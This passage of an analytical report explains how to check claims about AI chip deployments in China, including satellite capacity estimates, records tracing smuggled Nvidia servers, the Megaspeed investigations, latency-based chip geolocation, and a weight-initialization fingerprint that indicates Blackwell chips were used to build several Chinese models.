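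The chip type is an assumption, though a fairly safe one, because Huawei owns the site and makes the chips. Huawei also appears to have sold enough chips to fill the site. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that it had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would need only about 11 percent of the 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives broadly similar totals, with 507,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. None of these figures shows which chips went to Horinger. The images are also consistent with the same 170 megawatts powering about 81,000 B200s, which would have a capacity of roughly 200,000 H100e.

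Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger, almost a fourfold range. This is too wide to settle whether Horinger is the largest AI data center in China, since they think two others may match or slightly exceed it. The interval still supports their main comparison, with Colossus 2 in Memphis, which they say has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Even if Horinger had 141,000 H100e, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large, if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

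According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared its cooling-based estimate of 286 megawatts with estimates based on the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). These fall on either side of 286, but if 304 megawatts is everything the substation can deliver, that has to cover cooling as well as computing. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 217 to 253 megawatts would be left for computing, so Huawei couldn't use all 286 at once without another supply. Even the low end would be just enough for the 216 megawatts that Epoch AI expects the four buildings to use.

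The directory's $6.4 billion cost figure for Horinger isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI calculates costs from IT power, at $38 billion per gigawatt. Any error in the power figure would also make the cost wrong.

For Building 6, which was still under construction in August 2026, Epoch AI works backward from a chip count to power. According to a report, the building can support 100,000 AI chips and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI applies the same 76 percent occupancy to that number, and the resulting 76,000 chips add 135 megawatts to its projection. Because this part of the projection relies on the report, it is not evidence that the report is true.

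### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from an image. The Federation replied that images can still support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI went further in 2025, saying that with permits and hardware specifications it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

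Later results partly resolve Heim and Pilz's objection about power. Capacity estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one and is enough for most disputes about whether a site is large enough. But Heim and Pilz's point about consumption still stands, because these estimates don't show how much power a site is using. The cooling towers in Omaha could remove 210 megawatts of heat whether Google was producing 20 megawatts or 200.

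They were also right about chip type. Epoch AI identifies the type from sales, disclosures and ownership, so its analysts don't need to see inside the building's fence to do it. Even a perfect power figure doesn't determine the number of chips unless the type is known, since 100 megawatts would support about 48,000 B200s or 66,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

The Federation suggests studying images taken before a building has a roof, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. This count wouldn't depend on cooling, but the Federation doesn't test the idea, and racks differ greatly in how many chips they hold.

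The method is better at refuting a claim like the official's than at confirming it. If a checker estimated the alleged hall's IT power at 5 megawatts, the hall would be too small for five thousand Blackwells, which need about 10.4 megawatts, even if the true figure were twice the estimate. A hall with 50 megawatts of IT power could easily power them, but it could instead contain 33,000 Huawei chips and no Blackwells.

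## Tracing which chips went where and who uses them

A checker who wants to know which chips a data hall contains has to trace them through tenders, customs entries, loan filings, court papers and inspection reports. Each covers a different step between the factory and the hall, and it is easy to mistake proof of one step for proof of the next.

### What each record proves

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
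|---|---|---|
| Tender or investment approval | Somebody planned to install the chips | Whether anyone bought them, or could |
| Customs record | Somebody declared certain goods at a border on a certain date | What was in the crates, and where they went next |
| Company register | Who owned a firm on a certain date | Who owns any particular chip |
| Loan or lease filing | A borrower pledged the listed equipment | How the equipment got there, and whether it is at the stated address |
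| Court papers before a verdict | What prosecutors allege | Whether the allegation is true |
| Serial number | Which unit it is and, if the maker cooperates, who first bought it | Every later sale |
| Site visit | The chips were there that day | Where they were the day after |

Court papers may leave out the name a checker needs. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro had worked with a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as a Bangkok firm and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several end customers. It attributes both claims to unnamed people rather than to the court papers.

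Charges can also be narrower than they first appear. According to Singapore Law Watch, prosecutors in Singapore accuse two men of defrauding Super Micro by falsely stating that servers would go only to the authorized end user. A conviction would prove the false statement, but not that the servers reached China or even that they contained Nvidia chips.

### A Blackwell rack in Shanghai

*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a November 2026 Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, describes the best-documented case of Blackwell chips in China. It reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, to a local bank as collateral for a loan. The bank's filing listed the rack's serial number and its location, a data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Bloomberg entered the serial number in a public warranty database,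 which listed the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and showed a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72.

Three days later, Gigabyte confirmed part of the route. It had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The company said it did not know how the equipment had got to Shanghai.

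The chain runs from Gigabyte to an unnamed Malaysian customer, then through an unknown number of intermediaries to Shanghai Shuoyao. The evidence for the first step is strong, because Gigabyte had no reason to invent a fact that embarrassed it. The evidence that the equipment reached Shanghai Shuoyao is a little weaker. Gigabyte confirmed that the serial numbers belong to real equipment, but a dishonest borrower could have copied them from a rack somewhere else. That is unlikely, since the bank was lending 96 million yuan. The Malaysian customer could settle the question by showing whether it still has the rack.

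The available evidence doesn't establish who the Malaysian customer was, so a checker should leave the name blank. There are grounds to suspect Speedmatrix, which is the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed, and in 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai project to represent its own largest data center. Shipping records also show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit. But Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

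In May 2025, another company at the same data center, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia that customs paperwork described as "storage chassis". The product code was for computing servers, and the unit price of $264,108 was too high for a storage chassis but normal for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell that includes the H100 and H200. The record is good evidence of a false description, but not of how the GB300 rack arrived, because Gigabyte shipped that rack months later.

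The shipment also doesn't clearly match the Hopper servers that Shanghai Kezhan listed in its own loan documents. At the stated price, $11 million buys about 42 units, while the company listed 32 servers with H200 chips and gave no serial numbers. The 32 may have been among the 42. A matching company and a plausible price are reasons to look for an identifier that appears in both records, such as a serial number or a waybill number. A checker needs one before treating the records as describing the same goods.

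Records of chips' onward shipment into China are rarer than records of their first shipment abroad. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. These shipments show that diversion happens, but their value is a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars in diverted chips that US officials suspect.

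Sometimes a filing gives enough numbers to suggest the type of chip without naming it. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters story about companies connected to Megaspeed's founder, describes a transaction, recorded in a Chinese central-bank registry, that covered 128 servers with eight graphics processors each. The stated total for these 1,024 chips was 989 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), or 0.97 petaflops per chip. The H100 and the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and could sell there until late 2023, both have a peak of 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The figures therefore fit both a banned chip and one that somebody may have imported lawfully, and Reuters was right to say that the records don't establish that the servers contained prohibited chips.

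### The planned data centers in Xinjiang

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in the country's western deserts. According to The Decoder's summary, the plans covered 39 data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with about 70 percent of the computing capacity in one government-backed complex near the Gobi Desert town of Yiwu. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg's journalists worked from investment approvals, bidding papers and corporate disclosures, and confirmed that there was a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu. Its headline presents the planned chips as already obtained, although the article leaves open whether China can get them at all.

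Some of the plans were specific enough to check later. Nyocor, an energy company, intended to install 250 H100 servers (about 2,000 chips) in a first phase and lease them to a firm called Infinigence AI. A checker could look for a delivery to Nyocor, a lease to Infinigence or a data hall of the right size.

But the documents did not explain how anyone would get the chips, and the companies and officials declined to comment. The Bloomberg article's main caveat, as quoted on the blog skybrian-links, is that Bloomberg had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. It had not found smaller numbers gathered in central locations either. People familiar with the US investigations said they believed there were banned chips in China but knew of no smuggling network that could bring more than 100,000 to one place. Their doubts deserve some weight, though less than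 if they had known about the construction in Xinjiang before Bloomberg asked, which none of them had.

Nvidia warned that data centers built from smuggled products would not be efficient or easy to expand, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. This gives buyers a reason to prefer lawful chips, but those who can't get them may accept the inefficiency.

Capacity estimates are another way to check such plans. An H100 or H200 draws 700 watts, or about 1.22 kilowatts including servers and networking, so 115,000 of them would need 140 megawatts of IT power, and the Yiwu complex would need roughly 98. If the finished complex has cooling for only 20 megawatts, its owners did not carry out the plan as written, but cooling for 100 megawatts would not rule out that the halls are full of Huawei chips. Finding H200s at Yiwu would no longer prove smuggling either,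 because the US government has decided since Bloomberg's report to allow some H200 sales to China.

### Megaspeed's imports

Unlike the Xinjiang case, where there were plans but no known deliveries, the Megaspeed case has records of very large deliveries, and the question is where the chips are now.

Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath Online cites. More than half were Blackwells. The two totals are consistent with each other, working out to about $34,000 per chip. C4ADS also gives $4.6 billion, but it cites Bloomberg and The New York Times, so its figure should not count as a second measurement.

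Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centers, according to an account of Bloomberg's December 2025 reporting reposted by MEXC. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the warehouses held the rest of the imported chips. They would have had to hold about 60,000, since at least 68,000 Blackwells were imported.

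In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it made the weaker claim that it had identified "substantially" all of the products, and said it would visit again.

The gap does not prove diversion. Megaspeed may have been storing chips while it waited for halls to be finished, and the customs totals would count a chip twice if somebody moved it from Indonesia to Malaysia. Leases could help test the storage explanation, because chips in use need power. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* cites a Bloomberg report that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from the operator DayOne. If all of that is IT power, it could run about 8,600 B200s, while 68,000 would need about 142 megawatts. Megaspeed also rented space from at least one other landlord until February 2026, so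 a checker would need every lease before drawing a conclusion.

In September 2024, an official of the US export-control agency visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia products still in their boxes. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* places the data center in Sedenak Tech Park. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the same reporting, officials worried that somebody might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection, and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. The products could also have been in their boxes because they had just been delivered.

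Three governments are now investigating:

- **United States.** The Justice and Commerce Departments said in November 2026 that the investigation began in 2024, that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix went on receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission.
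- **Singapore.** Police are examining whether servers that companies had declared for Malaysia went on to another country, CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports.
- **Malaysia.** Anyone may import AI chips without a permit, but re-exporting high-performance American ones has required a permit since July 2025. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* quotes the trade ministry's warning that its routine visits to Speedmatrix's data centers do not clear the company.

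On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The rule does not state that a diversion occurred.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes serial numbers and locations, others could compare them with the shipping records. If it says only that it has found all the chips, that would be much weaker evidence, since Megaspeed is paying for the work.

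### Data centers that were reportedly taken apart after inspection

An accurate site visit can still mislead if the owner moves the chips afterwards. In December 2025, The Information reported such a scheme, citing six people with knowledge of DeepSeek's chips. According to The Decoder's account of the allegations, sellers lawfully delivered the chips to data centers in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia or a partner company set them up and checked that they worked. Dealers later allegedly took the servers apart, got the parts through customs by deception and rebuilt the servers in China. They reportedly preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move than large racks.

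Nvidia, which called the story unsubstantiated, also said it had received no tips about such sites and that it follows up on reports of smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable. The denial is about what Nvidia knew, so a scheme designed to deceive the company could still have succeeded. But The Information's account doesn't identify a building, dealer or country, so an outsider can't look for the empty hall.

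The rack in Shanghai gives the story only limited support. A GB300 NVL72 can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so its presence there makes it hard to maintain, as Nvidia's chief executive once did, that Blackwell systems are too big to smuggle. But the account describes small servers, and this is a 72-chip rack. Nobody has reported that it passed through a sham data center, and nothing connects it to DeepSeek.

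The best protection against such a scheme is an unannounced return visit. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. An auditor can check a random sample instead of every server. If 10 percent of a large shipment is missing, a sample of 30 serial numbers has a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing server (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditor has to draw the sample from the seller's shipping list, because a sample drawn from the servers on site can't include any that are missing.

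### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can also use Blackwells without bringing any into China. It can rent a cluster abroad, send its training data there, run the training remotely and copy the finished weights home. Traces of Blackwells in a model's weights therefore don't show that any Blackwells are in China.

Training data are easy to transport. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes of text per token come to 132 terabytes, or seven large hard drives. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there.

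Megaspeed's business consists largely of such rentals. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in 2024 and remained its largest customer. Alibaba therefore very likely used chips that Megaspeed owned. The report doesn't show which chips it used or for which models, and it isn't evidence that the chips left Southeast Asia. A checker would need a contract, invoices, usage logs or a witness to connect a particular model with a particular rented hall.

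Whether a rental was lawful depends on when it took place. In late 2025, Thairath Online described renting to Chinese companies outside China as permitted. In November 2026, the United States expanded its restrictions on Chinese firms' access to American hardware. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that since 19 November, shipments of high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have required a license, with an exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries. A checker should apply the rules in force during the training.

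### Locating a chip by signal delay

A timed signal can show that a chip is still near the place where its owner says it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the answer took. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so:

Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

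A chip that replies within 12 milliseconds is at most 1,200 kilometers from the server. If the server is in Singapore, that range includes all the data centers in Johor, just across the strait, and excludes all of mainland China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

The test can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because an operator can delay the answer but can't make light travel faster. A 12-millisecond answer therefore proves that the chip isn't in Shanghai, but a 60-millisecond answer doesn't prove that it is, since a chip in Johor behind a slow network could take just as long. Radio and laser links through air are faster than fiber, at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious checker would raise the 12-millisecond limit to 1,800 kilometers. From Singapore, that still falls short of China's southern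 island of Hainan.

The random number stops the operator from preparing an answer in advance. The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could use another machine near the server to answer in the chip's place. Even a perfect test locates only the chip, and its user may be in another country.

According to The Decoder, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was developing a feature to track the location of Blackwell and later chips. The Decoder noted that the feature could make smuggled hardware much harder to operate if many owners adopted it. Smugglers have good reason not to, so a voluntary feature would mostly confirm the location of chips that weren't smuggled. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips.

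Outsiders can use these measurements only if someone publishes them. A useful release would include each chip's identifier and signed answer, the server's location, and the date and delay of each test. Others could then repeat the calculation and compare the identifiers with shipping records.

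## Checking claims about a training run

A developer usually describes a training run by the size of the model, the amount of text, the number and type of chips, and how long they ran. These figures constrain one another, so a checker can calculate one from the others and see whether the result is possible. Published model weights may also contain traces of the chips used in training.

### Whether the numbers fit together

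The usual estimate of the work in a training run is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. For each token, the chips multiply by each weight and add the result, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use a small share of their weights for any one token. The formula leaves out some of the work, such as relating tokens to one another, so *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) treats its results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

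DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Two results follow:

Length of the run = 2,664,000 hours ÷ 2,048 = 1,301 hours, or 54 days

Speed per chip = 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600 seconds) = 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

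The H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the chips ran at about 35 percent of their peak. That is believable, since Huawei reported 30 percent for a tuned run on roughly 6,000 of its own chips. DeepSeek did much of the calculation in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high, and the chips ran at only 17 percent of that peak. A checker who compares two runs should therefore use the same kind of peak for both.

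This kind of check can catch an impossible claim. If DeepSeek had said that 500 H800s did the same work in 54 days, each chip would have needed to run at 142 percent of its 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or at 71 percent of its 8-bit peak, which is four times what DeepSeek's real figures imply.

This check can't catch a careful lie, because DeepSeek supplied nearly all the inputs. An outsider can work out the number of active parameters from the published files, but has to trust DeepSeek's figures for tokens and chip-hours. The check also can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, which was banned in China, because the two have the same peak speed. The numbers cover only the final run. Cunningham estimates that a final run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, so a developer that used 2,048 chips for the final run may have used many more during development.

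### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a test that doesn't rely on what developers say. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looks for initialization fingerprints, traces of how a particular kind of chip generated a model's starting values.

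Every weight needs a starting value before training can adjust it. PyTorch, the software that DePue examined, gets these values from a random number generator called Philox. Philox's output looks random but follows entirely from a number called the seed, so the same seed and settings always produce the same values.

A chip fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the work among threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed. The threads fill one position each, in order, then repeat from the next empty position. The number of threads therefore determines which position each number fills.

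DePue illustrates this with 48 and 40 workers. With 48, worker 1 puts three numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. The table shows which worker fills some of the positions in each case.

| Position | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 40 | Worker 40, first number | Worker 40, first number |
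| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 81 | Worker 33, second number | Worker 1, third number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

Only the first 40 positions receive the same number in both cases, which is about 6 percent of a row of 640 positions. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the same share for DePue's example.

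On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processor units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. When PyTorch fills a large enough block of weights, it uses 2,048 threads per unit.

| Chips | Processor units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200 and H800, of the Hopper generation | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300, of the Blackwell generation | 148 | 303,104 |
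| GB200 and GB300, also Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

A block of fewer than 270,336 weights can't be used to tell these chips apart. No thread on any of them fills a second position, so the layout is the same on all of them.

Training then changes most of the weights but leaves some almost untouched. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and if a token never occurs in the training text, its row barely changes. Even the weights that do change keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

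To read the trace, DePue calculates the starting values that different combinations of seed and thread count would produce and compares them with the published weights. He then tests the best-fitting combination, without further adjustment, on weights that he left out of the search. A search through trillions of combinations will find some that fit by luck, but those would fail on the new weights.

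### Six models that fit Blackwell

DePue found layouts that match Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese developers.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Units | Chips that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
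| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

Chance can't explain the matches. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, and measured each fit in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what unrelated numbers would give. He expected the best accidental fit to reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious. If accidental fits follow a normal distribution, only about one in 270 searches of this size would produce a fit of 8 sigma or more. The best fits for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reaches 20.

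A high sigma doesn't rule out a mistake in the method, such as a wrong belief about which chips produce which layout, but the tests on real chips address that. According to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then ran unmodified PyTorch with it on an H100 and a B300. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that 16 of the remaining 24 rows were highly correlated with the starting values and that training had partly changed the other 8. The H100 reproduced none of the V4-Flash rows. It did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values of V3, while the B300 failed to reproduce those. Changing the seed by one broke the matches.

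This is the strongest evidence in DePue's report. The seed and software were the same, so the difference between the two results must come from the chips. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 preserved rows that DePue tested.

He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. A method that is wrong in 12 percent of cases would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting all 24 right, so the true error rate is probably below 12 percent. One of the 24, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, tests the 152-unit reading. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of the model's training, and the model gives the same reading as Kimi K3.

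The older models are also a useful control. DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash are all consistent with Hopper chips, as are the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. A method that indicated Blackwell for every model would not have produced these results.

### AMD chips as an alternative

DePue identified one other chip that could have left the same layouts, AMD's MI300X. It has 304 processor units, and when DePue ran one with only 148 or 152 of them active, it reproduced the Blackwell layouts. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

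For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he could rule out AMD, because its chips and Nvidia's give slightly different results in one of the calculations. The surviving weights include 377 values for which the results differ. Of these, 363 match Nvidia's result, none match AMD's, and 14 match neither, perhaps because training changed them slightly.

The same test could not settle the matter for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, since a developer would have had to set up its whole cluster in an unusual way. The argument is strongest for MiniMax-M3, because a reading of 148 would require switching off an unusual number of units on every chip, whereas a developer could get 152, exactly half of 304, by splitting each chip into two equal parts. For some of these models, there are other reasons to doubt AMD. DeepSeek released V4-Pro alongside V4-Flash, which it initialized on Nvidia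 chips. In July, four months before DePue found a layout in Moonshot's Kimi K3 that fits Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300s and had used others in Thailand.

### From starting values to training

A fingerprint identifies the chips that generated a model's starting values, which may not be the chips that trained it. Generating these values is a tiny part of the work, so a developer could do it on a few Blackwells and train the model on other hardware. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* says the models were trained on the restricted chips, but DePue says the fingerprint supports this conclusion without proving it.

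The conclusion is still probably right. Training software normally creates the starting values at the start of the job, on the machines that will do the training. A developer with thousands of other chips ready to train would have little reason to create them on Blackwells first. Anyone rejecting the inference for V4 would have to explain why DeepSeek did this for both versions.

Developers also build new models from old ones, and the fingerprint carries over. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with more post-training (the stages after pre-training), so the six models represent perhaps five separate runs. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, has mostly Hopper-era weights, but a small part fits the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added this part later, on newer machines.

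Inheritance also limits what a Hopper reading proves. If Alibaba used Blackwells to continue training an older model that it had started on Hopper chips, the result could still read as Hopper. The lack of a Blackwell fingerprint therefore doesn't rule out that Alibaba or the other developers in that group used Blackwells. A Hopper reading also doesn't show that a developer obeyed the law, because it is consistent with both the banned H100 and the once-legal H800.

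The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips were, because a developer can rent them abroad. The US government alleges that Moonshot both rented chips abroad and bought its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. In late November, it said that data centers would need a license to rent out computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. All six models were out by then, so their fingerprints can't show a breach of that rule.

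Judging by the readings, DeepSeek probably had access to two kinds of Blackwell system, perhaps in two places. V4-Flash fits the B200 or B300, which companies commonly buy in servers of eight chips, while V4-Pro fits the GB200 or GB300, which usually come in racks of 72. The Information's sources said that smugglers preferred the eight-chip servers, so the V4-Flash reading fits their story better. A rack is easier to rent abroad than to smuggle, although the one in Shanghai shows that smuggling a rack is possible.

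### How many chips the runs needed

DePue estimated the size of each run by dividing the number of operations by the speed of a Blackwell. He assumed that the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash, and that the same kind of chip did the initialization and the training.

| Model | Fewest Blackwells | Best estimate | Most Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
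| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

As a test, DePue applied the calculation to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. This is weaker support than it appears, because his inputs were close to what DeepSeek's own figures imply, which is a 54-day run at 35 percent of peak. At 35 percent, V3 needed about 110,000 chip-days, which 2,000 to 2,500 chips would complete in 44 to 55 days, so the calculation must have used a run length close to 54 days. If he had assumed two to three months, as he did for most of the new models, he would have got about 1,200 to 1,800 chips. He had no disclosed run length for the new models.

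The estimates have also changed between versions of the report. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of about 12,000 for the five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the table add up to only 6,600 to 9,250. DePue says he isn't confident in the numbers, so a checker should quote them only as ranges.

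They roughly agree with the earlier leak. Kasanmascheff puts the number of Blackwells in The Information's report at about 2,000, while other accounts give several thousand. Either number would have been enough for V4-Pro if DePue's best estimate is right.

### Independent checks and the developers' silence

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results independently, but he doesn't name them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, and an anonymous check is hard to weigh. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime. The analysis found that the public code came with data for five sets of weights, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. DePue offers reviewers the scripts and test outputs for those two models on request. As of 14 November, no outside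 group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

Repeating the main test should be easy. Anyone can download V4-Flash, rent a B300 for a short time and run the standard software with the published seed. If the rows match, the reader no longer has to trust DePue, his unnamed reviewers or any government. This is an advantage over the claim of February 2026, which gave outsiders no evidence to examine. But the physical tests cover only V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so the readings for the other models depend on the statistical search.

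The Vanguard USA found no comment from the four developers in the coverage it reviewed. Their silence is weak evidence at most, because a company that had rented Blackwells lawfully might also say nothing to avoid inviting tighter rules.

DePue found no recognizable fingerprint in a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have used different software, initialized the weights on different chips or cleaned the files. The American official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of Blackwell from the model it released in the spring, but it evidently left this fingerprint in V4-Flash and V4-Pro.

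### What DeepSeek may have done on Huawei chips

When DeepSeek released its V4 preview on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. That report is compatible with the Blackwell fingerprint if DeepSeek used different chips for different stages.

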